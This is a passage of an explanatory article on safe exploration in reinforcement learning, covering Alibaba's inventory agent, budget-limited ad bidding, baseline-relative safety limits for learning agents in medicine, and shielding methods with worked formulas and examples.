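Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer where several of Xie's co-authors work, weighs shortages against turnover time instead. It measures shortages by the stockout rate, the share of days that end with no stock. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, so a product with 300 units in stock and sales of 20 a day has a turnover time of 15 days. In one set of tests, the agent's objective made a one-point fall in the stockout rate worth roughly as much as a two-day fall in turnover time. The agent would therefore accept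 a one-point rise in the stockout rate to cut turnover time by three days. Xie and colleagues avoid using the costs b and h in practice because they are hard to measure, partly because a shop can't observe the sales it missed.

### Demand that nobody records

If a shop stocks 100 units and sells all 100, it knows only that demand was at least 100. An agent that mistakes sales for demand can keep ordering less, even when every sale is recorded accurately. Suppose the agent always orders its average recorded sales, in the example where average demand is 100. It starts with 100 units and sells 92 on average, so it orders 92 and sells 87, then orders 87 and sells 84.

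To learn how high demand goes, the agent sometimes has to order more than seems worthwhile. An order of 160 would reveal the full demand in almost every period, but would cost about 25 more per period, on average, than the best order. When shortages are expensive, the agent needs few such experiments, because the best order of 126 already reveals the full demand in 90% of periods. If shortages and surpluses cost the same, the best order is 100, and the agent misses part of the demand in half of all periods. A strict cap on stock makes this worse, because an agent limited to 100 units would never find out whether customers might buy 130.

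Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time a product sold out. For example, if 50 units sold out by noon and customers normally buy half of a day's total by then, demand for the day was probably about 100 units. The estimate can be wrong because a morning rush may not continue into the afternoon.

Apart from the missing sales, records of demand are unusually useful, because customers would mostly have wanted the same goods whatever the agent had ordered. Engineers can therefore replay last year's demand and calculate how any other policy would have done, whereas doctors can't replay a patient's illness with a different drug. Inventory control thus comes close to meeting the fourth of the five conditions that make safe regions work for robots, which is about knowing the dynamics. It fails the first, because an empty shelf is not harm in itself, and the third, because no order is certain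 to prevent a shortage.

### A million ordering decisions at Alibaba

Until recently, most evidence for reinforcement learning in stock control came from benchmarks. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reinforcement learning could match strong conventional rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning. But since October 2025, a single reinforcement learning policy has managed all the stock that Alibaba itself owns and sells on its platform Tmall. This stock covers over 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, with more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

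The main technical safeguard is a formula for the order:

order = max( target − stock on hand and on the way, 0 )

A neural network sets the target by weighting past demand, forecasts and a constant. If the target is 126 units and the company already has 90, it orders 36, and if it has 150, it orders nothing. Without the formula, the network would choose the order directly and might order a large amount of a product that already fills the warehouse. Xie and colleagues point out that the formula does not rule this out, since the network could learn a target that cancels it out. The formula does make such orders less likely, especially when there is little time for tuning. In a test on past data, the same learning algorithm had a stockout rate 10.1 percentage points higher and a turnover time 6.1 days longer when it chose orders directly than when it used the formula.

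Alibaba also introduced the agent in stages:

| Date | Products | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | Stockout rate down 0.83%, turnover time down 9.5 days |
| April 2025 | All imported products and 87% of domestic ones | Turnover time down 1 day (imported) and 2 days (domestic), no clear change in stockouts |
| October 2025 | All products | – |

The first result probably overstates the agent's benefit. Alibaba chose products with serious stock problems for the trial and compared them with the other 90% of imported products. Products at their worst tend to improve anyway, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. The April figures are more representative, but they compare the agent with a simulation of the old policy that uses actual delivery times. Alibaba estimates that the April reduction amounted to 350 million yuan of stock out of an assumed 5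 billion, saving about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.

Alibaba retrains the policy about every six weeks, and turnover times for imported products stayed low as retraining continued. In July and August 2025, they were 20% lower than a year before, though other changes may have contributed. In all these tests, the company judged the agent by its average results and by comparison with the policy it replaced.

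### Why no single bid is unsafe

Bidding for advertising slots is a different kind of decision with a similar notion of safety. When someone opens a shopping app, an auction decides which advertisement appears. Most advertisers leave the bidding to a program that has a fixed daily budget and adjusts its bids through the day. Its state is the money left, the time left and the money spent, and its reward is the value of the slots it wins.

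In *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) warn that a bidding program can use up its budget at high prices or bid so low that it hardly spends anything. They argue that these dangers come from a series of bids rather than from one bid in one state. A strangely high bid does no harm if the program bids sensibly afterwards and the day's total is still good, and a sensible bid does not help if a series of absurd ones follows. They contrast this with robotics, where a single action, such as dashing against a wall, can put the robot in danger at once.

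A safe region can still express the budget limit. Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* that real advertising systems stop bidding automatically when the money runs out, so no sequence of bids can exceed the budget. But a program that wastes the whole budget early in the morning also stays within this limit.

Mou and colleagues therefore define safety by comparison with the bidding policy already in use, the baseline policy. If V is the expected total value won in a day, μ the baseline and π the policy that explores, the requirement is

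V(μ) − V(π) ≤ ε

In their tests, ε was 5% of V(μ). To meet the requirement, the exploring policy copies the baseline for most of the day. During one block of ΔT consecutive steps, it may bid up to ξ above or below what the baseline would bid, where

ξ ≤ ε / ( L × γ^t₁ × ΔT )

Here t₁ is the step at which exploration starts, γ is the discount factor, and L is the most that a one-unit change in one bid can alter the value won from then on. Suppose the baseline wins a value of 1,000 a day, so the permitted loss is 50. If L is 5, γ is 1 and the program explores for 10 steps, each bid can differ from the baseline's by at most 50/(5 × 10) = 1 unit. If it explores for 20 steps, the limit is half a unit.

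This range resembles a safe region for bids, but it only marks which bids the proof covers. A bid outside it is not dangerous in itself. The proof also requires a reliable value for L, which Mou and colleagues derive from assumptions about how quickly the number of wins grows with the bid and how much the remaining budget is worth. If many slots sell at nearly the same price, a slightly higher bid can win them all at once, which makes L large and the permitted range small.

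In a live test with 1,300 advertisers on Taobao, another Alibaba platform, the exploring policy won 1.83% less value than the baseline. A version that randomly varied the baseline's bids won 3.32% less. Both losses are within the 5% limit, but they are averages, so some advertisers may have lost much more. Policies later trained on the collected data beat a leading simulator-trained method by 3.2% in the first round and 3.75% in the fourth.

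### A simulator that ranked the policies wrongly

Mou and colleagues explored on the real system because their simulator was misleading. They ranked ten bidding policies in the simulator and then ran each in a live *A/B test*, which compares two policies on separate groups at the same time.

| Rank in the simulator | Change in the live test | Rank in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5% | 9 |
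| 2 | +3.1% | 6 |
| 3 | −3.2% | 10 |
| 4 | +1.2% | 7 |
| 5 | +4.3% | 2 (tied) |
| 6 | +4.3% | 2 (tied) |
| 7 | +4.4% | 1 |
| 8 | −1.5% | 8 |
| 9 | +3.6% | 5 |
| 10 | +3.8% | 4 |

Of the ten policies, the one that ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the live test, and the one that ranked last came fourth. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.5, but ten policies are too few to show that the simulator was worse than guessing.

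The mismatch arises partly because the real auction has two stages. A rough first stage cuts about a million advertisers to about a hundred, and a second stage picks the winner. The simulator contained only second-stage records, so it left out every auction in which the advertiser was eliminated in the first stage. It also kept market prices fixed, whereas real prices change as competitors change their bids. A walking robot can learn in a simulator because the floor does not change in response to the robot's improvement.

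*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that a live A/B test can also pick the worse algorithm, and can do so more often than an evaluation on past data. Past data can supply the same cases for both algorithms, so some of the errors cancel out in the comparison. The ranking table gives no margins of error, and differences such as 4.3% against 4.4% mean little. Only much larger errors could explain the gap between a loss of 2.5% and a gain of 4.4%.

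### What later bidding systems do

In the 2025 paper, Mou and colleagues went back to training on past data for safety reasons. Their new method plans how to spend the budget over the day, and a second model, trained on past results, scores each plan. Because those scores are unreliable for unfamiliar plans, the method keeps its plans close to good ones in the data. The second model correctly ranked pairs of real plans outside its training data about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In live tests with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days, the method increased the value of sales by 3.0% to 3.4% against four other methods.

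Staying close to past data limits performance if the past policy was too cautious. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, found that a planner trained on a narrow set of cautious bids, and then repeatedly on its own output, soon stopped improving. They then steered the planner towards plans that had high predicted returns and differed from anything in the data. Within three rounds, this planner outperformed one trained on the full dataset. These tests used a simulated benchmark, where bad bids cost advertisers no money.

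Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about single bids, warning in *HOBA* that one badly informed bid can exhaust a daily budget within minutes. The 2022 argument still holds in a narrower form, since under it, a bid is safe only if the rest of the day can still go well. A bid that spends the whole budget on poor slots leads to a dead end, and a region could usefully forbid it.

Their system, built for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, combines several such limits. Every two minutes, the part that learns during live use chooses among five to ten bidding programs that engineers have already tested. It never sets a bid itself. The system then restricts each bid to a range around the advertiser's target cost per sale or other desired action, and typically to within 20% of the previous bid. In December 2025 Kuaishou introduced the system to 5% of advertisements, then 20%, then all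 of them.

In the second stage, with 4,982 campaigns, the value of sales and other results rose by 8.1%. The share of campaigns that kept within their target cost, weighted by spending, rose from 90.0% to 93.2%. Campaigns accounting for the other 6.8% of spending went over their target, although Wu and colleagues write that their limits on bids guarantee that every bid meets the budget and cost constraints. These campaigns went over because average cost depends on which auctions a campaign wins and how many of those lead to a sale, and limits on individual bids do not control either.

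## Limits on falling below a baseline policy

Hospitals, schools and shops have established practices before anyone installs a learning agent. These may be far from perfect, but people know roughly what results they give. Designers who cannot define a sensible boundary around the safe states can instead use current practice as a baseline and require the agent never to do much worse while it learns. Researchers call this *conservative exploration*. The bidding program that could lose at most 5% of the baseline's value followed a rule of this kind.

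### Saving up for experiments

The rule is easiest to state when one choice does not affect the next, as when a website picks a headline for each visitor. Let r(a) be the average reward of action a, r_b the average reward of the baseline's action, and α the fraction the agent may lose. The rule is

r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × t × r_b at every step t

Suppose the baseline earns 10 per step and α is 5%. After 19 steps with the baseline, the agent has earned 190, which is the minimum the rule requires after 20 steps. It can therefore use the twentieth step for an experiment that earns nothing.

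Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) extended the rule to problems where actions also change the state in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. An experiment can then lose far more than one step's reward, because it may leave the agent in a state from which even the baseline does badly. The meaning of "doing as well as the baseline" also becomes less obvious, and they considered four definitions.

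One option is to compare long-run averages, the reward per step that each policy would settle at if it ran forever. This can mislead because the agent may still be far from that average. Suppose a shop's baseline earns 10 a day, while a new policy would eventually earn 12 a day but earns nothing in its first month. Under this definition, the new policy scores 360 after 30 days and the baseline scores 300, although the new policy has earned nothing.

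Comparing the rewards actually received avoids this error but makes the rule impossible to guarantee, since even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. Designers could allow for luck, but the allowance would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the rule would tolerate larger and larger losses. If each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the total is 100 after 100 steps and 1,000 after 10,000.

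A learning agent chooses its policy based on what it has seen so far, so the choice depends partly on chance, even though the expected reward of any given policy does not. A full expectation would have to average over all the policies the agent might have learned in other runs, but the agent has data from only one run. It could build a model of the environment and simulate its own learning many times, but that would take far too much computation, and the error would grow over time.

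Garcelon and colleagues therefore take the policies that the agent actually followed as given, and ask what that sequence of policies would earn on average. Bad luck with the outcomes then does not count against the agent, but a bad choice of policy does. The agent can check this version from its own data. If learning consists of separate episodes, the rule after k episodes is

V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) × k × V(μ)

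where V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under policy π and μ is the baseline. The agent only has estimates of these values, so it can satisfy the rule with high probability but not with certainty.

### Tests on stock and maintenance

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and every transition probability. It picks the policy that would be best if the environment were as favourable as the data allow, which draws the agent towards actions it has seldom tried. Then it calculates the reward that policy would collect if the environment were as unfavourable as the data allow. If the total reward would still satisfy the rule, the agent follows the new policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

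This caution does not slow learning much in the long run. Researchers measure learning by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. Garcelon and colleagues prove that regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does without the rule.

The main experiment was a stock-control problem. A shop with room for six units decides each month how many to order, pays for ordering and storage, and earns money on each sale. The baseline policy orders enough to bring the stock up to four units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline earned 0.565 a month in the long run, and the best policy earned 0.603. The conservative agent never broke the rule at any tested value of α. An agent without the rule broke it often in the first 15,000 months, especially when α was small.

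The shop was allowed to run out of stock. It earned nothing from an empty shelf, and the rule limited how much it could lose overall. The time scale is less encouraging, at 15,000 months, or 1,250 years. A retailer could learn faster by pooling data from many products, but only if those products sell in similar ways.

In a second test, the agent decided when to replace worn parts in a machine. The unconstrained agent violated the baseline constraint for 53% of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns, while the conservative agent never violated it. In a small grid with a trap, an unconstrained agent violated the constraint for 83% of the first 300 episodes.

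### One patient pays for the other nineteen

Building up an allowance for experiments is harmless when the same shop takes both the losses and the gains, but it looks much worse when each episode is a different person. With α at 5%, a hospital could give 19 patients the standard treatment, then use the accumulated allowance to give the twentieth a treatment with an expected value of zero.

Wanqiao Xu and colleagues argue in *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the average shortfall over episodes can expose a single patient or student to all the exploration.

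One remedy is to apply the limit to each episode separately. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires V(π_k) ≥ V(μ) − κ in every episode k, where κ is the permitted loss. Good results in earlier episodes can no longer offset a later loss, so the agent has to be careful from the start. At each step, the paper's algorithm, StepMix, follows either the baseline or an exploratory policy, and it raises the probability of following the exploratory policy as uncertainty about the results falls.

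With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, the regret of StepMix is at most about

√(H³SAK) + H³SA × Δ/κ²

apart from constants and logarithms. Δ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy. The first term is what an agent without any limit would pay. The second is the price of caution, and it hardly grows with the number of episodes, so a hospital that treats enough patients eventually recovers it. Halving the permitted loss quadruples this term. A limit on the running total is cheaper, with Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)) in place of Δ/κ². If Δ is 9 and κ is 1, protecting every episode multiplies the bound on the price of caution by ten.

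Even this limit can let the whole loss fall on a few patients, because V(π_k) is an average taken before the episode begins. Suppose the policy randomly gives each patient either the standard treatment, with 95% probability, or a worthless one, with 5% probability. Each patient's expected loss is 5%, so every episode satisfies a 5% limit, even though about one patient in twenty gets the worthless treatment.

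### A budget for each patient

Xu and colleagues apply the limit to what the agent actually does to each patient. At every step they compare two values. V^μ(s) is the expected result if the baseline takes over now, and Q^μ(s, a) is the expected result if the agent takes action a first and the baseline takes over afterwards. The difference is the *shortfall* of that action, and the sum over the episode may not exceed a budget η:

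Σₜ ( V^μ(sₜ) − Q^μ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ η

Suppose the result that counts is survival and the baseline is standard treatment. One patient's stay might go like this:

| What happens | Chance of survival if standard treatment follows | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient arrives | 80% | – |
| The agent chooses an unusual dose | 78% | 2 |
| The patient responds badly | 60% | – |
| The agent chooses another unusual dose | 57% | 3 |

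The patient's chance of survival has fallen by 23 points, but only 5 of them come from the agent's choices. The other 18 are bad luck and do not count toward the limit. The shortfall therefore separates a decline that the agent caused from one that would have happened anyway, which a region of the original states could not do. It resembles the excess risk of a treatment, except that it is measured against the baseline rather than the best available action. Like excess risk, it is an average over similar patients, so it does not show which of them a choice harmed.

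Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so the expected sum of the shortfalls equals V(μ) − V(π), the loss that the other definitions limit. Limiting the sum for each patient is stricter, because one patient's unused allowance cannot be used to experiment on another.

To stay within the budget, the agent explores until the sum reaches half of η and then follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. With a budget of 6 points, the agent in the table can still explore after its first choice, when the sum is 2, but must stop exploring after its second, when the sum is 5. The agent reserves half the budget because the sum may be just below η/2 when it takes its last exploratory action. If no single action adds more than η/2 to the sum, the total cannot exceed η. Following the baseline adds nothing on average, since Q^μ then equals V^μ.

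### Exploring in instalments

An agent that starts exploring at the beginning of every episode may use up its budget in the first few steps each time and never learn about later steps. In a ten-week course, for example, it might try many ways to teach the first two weeks and always teach the rest in the standard way.

Xu and colleagues solve this by exploring at different times in different episodes. If exploration stops in a certain state, the agent follows the baseline in the next episode until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. The exploratory parts, placed end to end, look like one uninterrupted episode of exploration. *Mind the Gap*, a 2021 workshop version of the work, calls this stitching. The agent learns what an unrestricted agent would have learned from that episode, but the losses from exploring are spread over several people.

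The drawback is that one episode's worth of exploration takes several episodes. Under the proof's assumptions, regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. According to *Mind the Gap*, safety multiplies regret by only a constant factor. StepMix's regret guarantee looks better because caution adds a separate term that becomes negligible in the long run, but StepMix guarantees less to each patient.

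Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated model of sepsis built from patient data. The agent performed well compared with the baseline for every simulated patient while it learned. This check requires a simulation, because nobody knows the true values of V^μ and Q^μ for a real patient.

### Assumptions that patients break

The guarantees depend on two assumptions that suit a shop better than a hospital. The first is that the agent can reach every state again, whatever policy it follows. Garcelon and colleagues make a similar assumption for learning without episodes, and their regret bound worsens as the slowest policy takes longer to get from one state to another.

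Stock levels satisfy this assumption well because the next delivery refills an empty shelf, but a patient's death violates it because no treatment leads from death to any other state. The hospital can continue learning from the next patient, but stitching also requires some later patient to reach the state where exploration stopped. Patients on standard treatment may never reach that state if only an unusual combination of drugs leads to it.

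The other assumption is that no single action has a shortfall of more than half the budget. With a budget of 6 percentage points of survival, this means that no available action can lower a patient's chance of survival by more than 3 points. Giving penicillin to someone with a severe allergy could lower it by far more. If that mistake lowers the chance of survival by 30 points, the budget would have to be at least 60 to satisfy the assumption, and the rule would then permit the mistake.

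This leaves fatal errors outside the scope of a method meant for patients, which is a serious gap. A hospital can partly close it by forbidding the known fatal errors outright, with a list of allergies and maximum doses, and using the shortfall to limit the many smaller risks that remain. The list works like an ordinary safe region, but it does not help with errors that nobody has thought of.

### The limit as a moving region

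The shortfall so far can be added to the state, like the remaining dose of a toxic drug. Call it D, with

D₁ = 0 and Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + V^μ(sₜ) − Q^μ(sₜ, aₜ)

The per-episode limit is then a region of the enlarged state, consisting of all pairs (s, D) with D ≤ η. If the baseline always takes the same action in the same state, this region is closed, because following the baseline leaves D unchanged. Following a baseline that chooses at random can increase D. For example, if the baseline chooses equally often between treatments with survival rates of 70% and 80%, its average is 75%, and each patient who gets the worse treatment has a shortfall of 5 percentage points.

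So a region can express the limit, but the agent can't directly measure whether it is inside that region. A robot arm can measure its distance to a person, and a hospital can count the milligrams of a drug, but D has to be calculated from estimates of V^μ and Q^μ. Small errors in these estimates add up. If the agent overestimates the value of every exploratory action by one point, ten such actions can leave a patient ten points worse off while its estimate of D stays at zero.

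The boundary also moves, because Xu and colleagues re-estimate the baseline from all the data collected so far. Suppose the standard first dose gives 80% survival and the agent discovers one that gives 85%. The better dose becomes the baseline, and the old one now has a shortfall of 5 percentage points. A doctor who kept giving the old dose would be using up the patient's budget. A hospital would therefore have to approve the procedure that keeps redrawing the boundary, whereas engineers can approve the boundary around a robot arm once and keep it for years.

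### When current practice is poor

The clearest objection to all these rules is that they permit bad care when the baseline is bad. If 70% of patients survive under current practice and 90% could, an agent that copies current practice has a shortfall of zero for every patient. It never breaks the rules, even though 20 in every 100 patients die avoidably.

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, explicitly assume a baseline whose actions are always free of risk. They consider this reasonable because most companies already have a working system. They apply their method to ranking documents in a search engine, where a mediocre result wastes a few seconds of the user's time. The assumption fails for sepsis, where standard treatment is also a working system but carries risk.

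Updating the baseline answers part of the objection. Once the data show that a better treatment exists, the baseline rises, and the agent may not fall far below the new level. Jagerman and colleagues use a similar method. Their agent replaces the current policy only when a cautious estimate of the new policy's performance is at least as high as a generous estimate of the current one's. The new policy then becomes the baseline for later comparisons.

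Whether each new baseline policy is better than the last depends on the quality of the estimates. Jagerman and colleagues prove that the probability of switching to a worse policy at any given time is at most 2δ, or 10% with the δ they used. That limit applies to each moment separately, so an agent that considers many replacements has many chances to make a mistake.

An updated baseline also reflects only what the agent has tried. If testing the better treatment would put any patient further below the baseline than the limit allows, the standard never rises to 90%. Patients treated before the discovery don't benefit either, because the old standard applied to their care. The limit therefore protects patients from the agent's experiments, but not from faults in the original practice.

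### Guarantees from past data

Designers can also test a new policy on past records before using it on anyone, usually by reweighting the records. If the old policy chose a certain dose 10% of the time and the new one would choose it every time, each recorded patient who received it counts ten times. In a long sequence of decisions the weights multiply, so if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recorded choices, that record counts 1,024 times. A few patients who happened to do well can then dominate the estimate, so designers need a margin of error as well as an average.

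Early methods of this kind guaranteed only that total reward would not fall. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) notes this restriction in its authors' own previous work. The published version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019), lets the user choose what must not get worse. For a policy learned from past data, the requirement is

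P( average harm under the new policy ≤ average harm under the initial policy ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user only has to be able to score the harm in a recorded episode. Thomas and colleagues show how to enforce such limits in a simpler prediction task. The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test it. Without the split, a candidate that did well by chance would be tested on the same data and pass. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution.

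They applied the idea to insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The harm to be avoided was low blood glucose, with a particularly large penalty for dangerously low values. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low glucose more common, even though its reward also penalised low glucose. The new algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Its true failure rate could still be up to about 1.5%, given the number of trials.

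The experiment was a proof of principle. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people, and Thomas and colleagues write that it isn't meant for direct clinical use. The guarantee also applies to an average over days, so a new policy could pass even if it caused fewer mild lows but one additional severe low, depending on how the user scores them. If the initial policy causes frequent lows, the new one may cause just as many.

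### Adding a shield

A limit relative to a baseline allows whatever the baseline does, however dangerous, while a limit on failure states allows any amount of poor performance that stops short of failure. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines the two limits, using only past data and a list of the unsafe states and the goal states. The paper points out that earlier methods for improving on a baseline assume that the baseline is safe.

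Their method first works out how risky each action could be. For every possible result of an action, it estimates the probability from the data and adds a margin on both sides:

margin = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

N is how often the action appears in the data for that state, and δ_T is the permitted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. Suppose an action appears 100 times, led to an unsafe state in 5% of cases, and δ_T is 0.001. The margin is about 19 points, so the true risk could be as high as 24%. If the limit is 20%, the shield blocks the action. With 170 examples and the same 5%, the margin shrinks to just under 15 points and the action passes. (This assumes that the agent is safe after any other result. The full calculation includes later risks.)

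The shield then changes the baseline by removing the blocked actions and dividing their probability equally among the allowed ones. Finally, an existing improvement method searches for a better policy among the allowed actions, and copies the corrected baseline wherever an action appears too rarely in the data. The new policy therefore doesn't copy the baseline's dangerous behavior when the data reveal it.

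Galesloot and colleagues tested this on four small simulated problems, with 1,000 runs for each setting. In one, a boat receives more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall, and in another, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with enough data the methods without a shield mostly caught up. In a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, though, the worst 1% of runs with the shield were better than the average run without it at every amount of data.

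The baselines were deliberately weak, which favoured the shield. The baseline policies acted at random half of the time in three of the problems and 95% of the time in the waterfall problem. A shield would have less to correct in a competent doctor's decisions. With little data, the agent on the lake avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

The risk over a whole episode can still be well above the 20% limit. The shield allows an action if the agent could keep the risk below 20% from that point on by acting as safely as possible. It does not count risks already taken, and the agent need not act as safely as possible afterwards. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a stronger guarantee for agents that learn during use. Under mild assumptions, its shield allows all the policies that are safe for every model that fits the data, and no others.

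Galesloot and colleagues also require designers to know the possible results of an action, though not how likely each one is. When no action meets the limit, the method allows the least risky action and any others that are nearly as safe. A hospital would often need this exception for its sickest patients.
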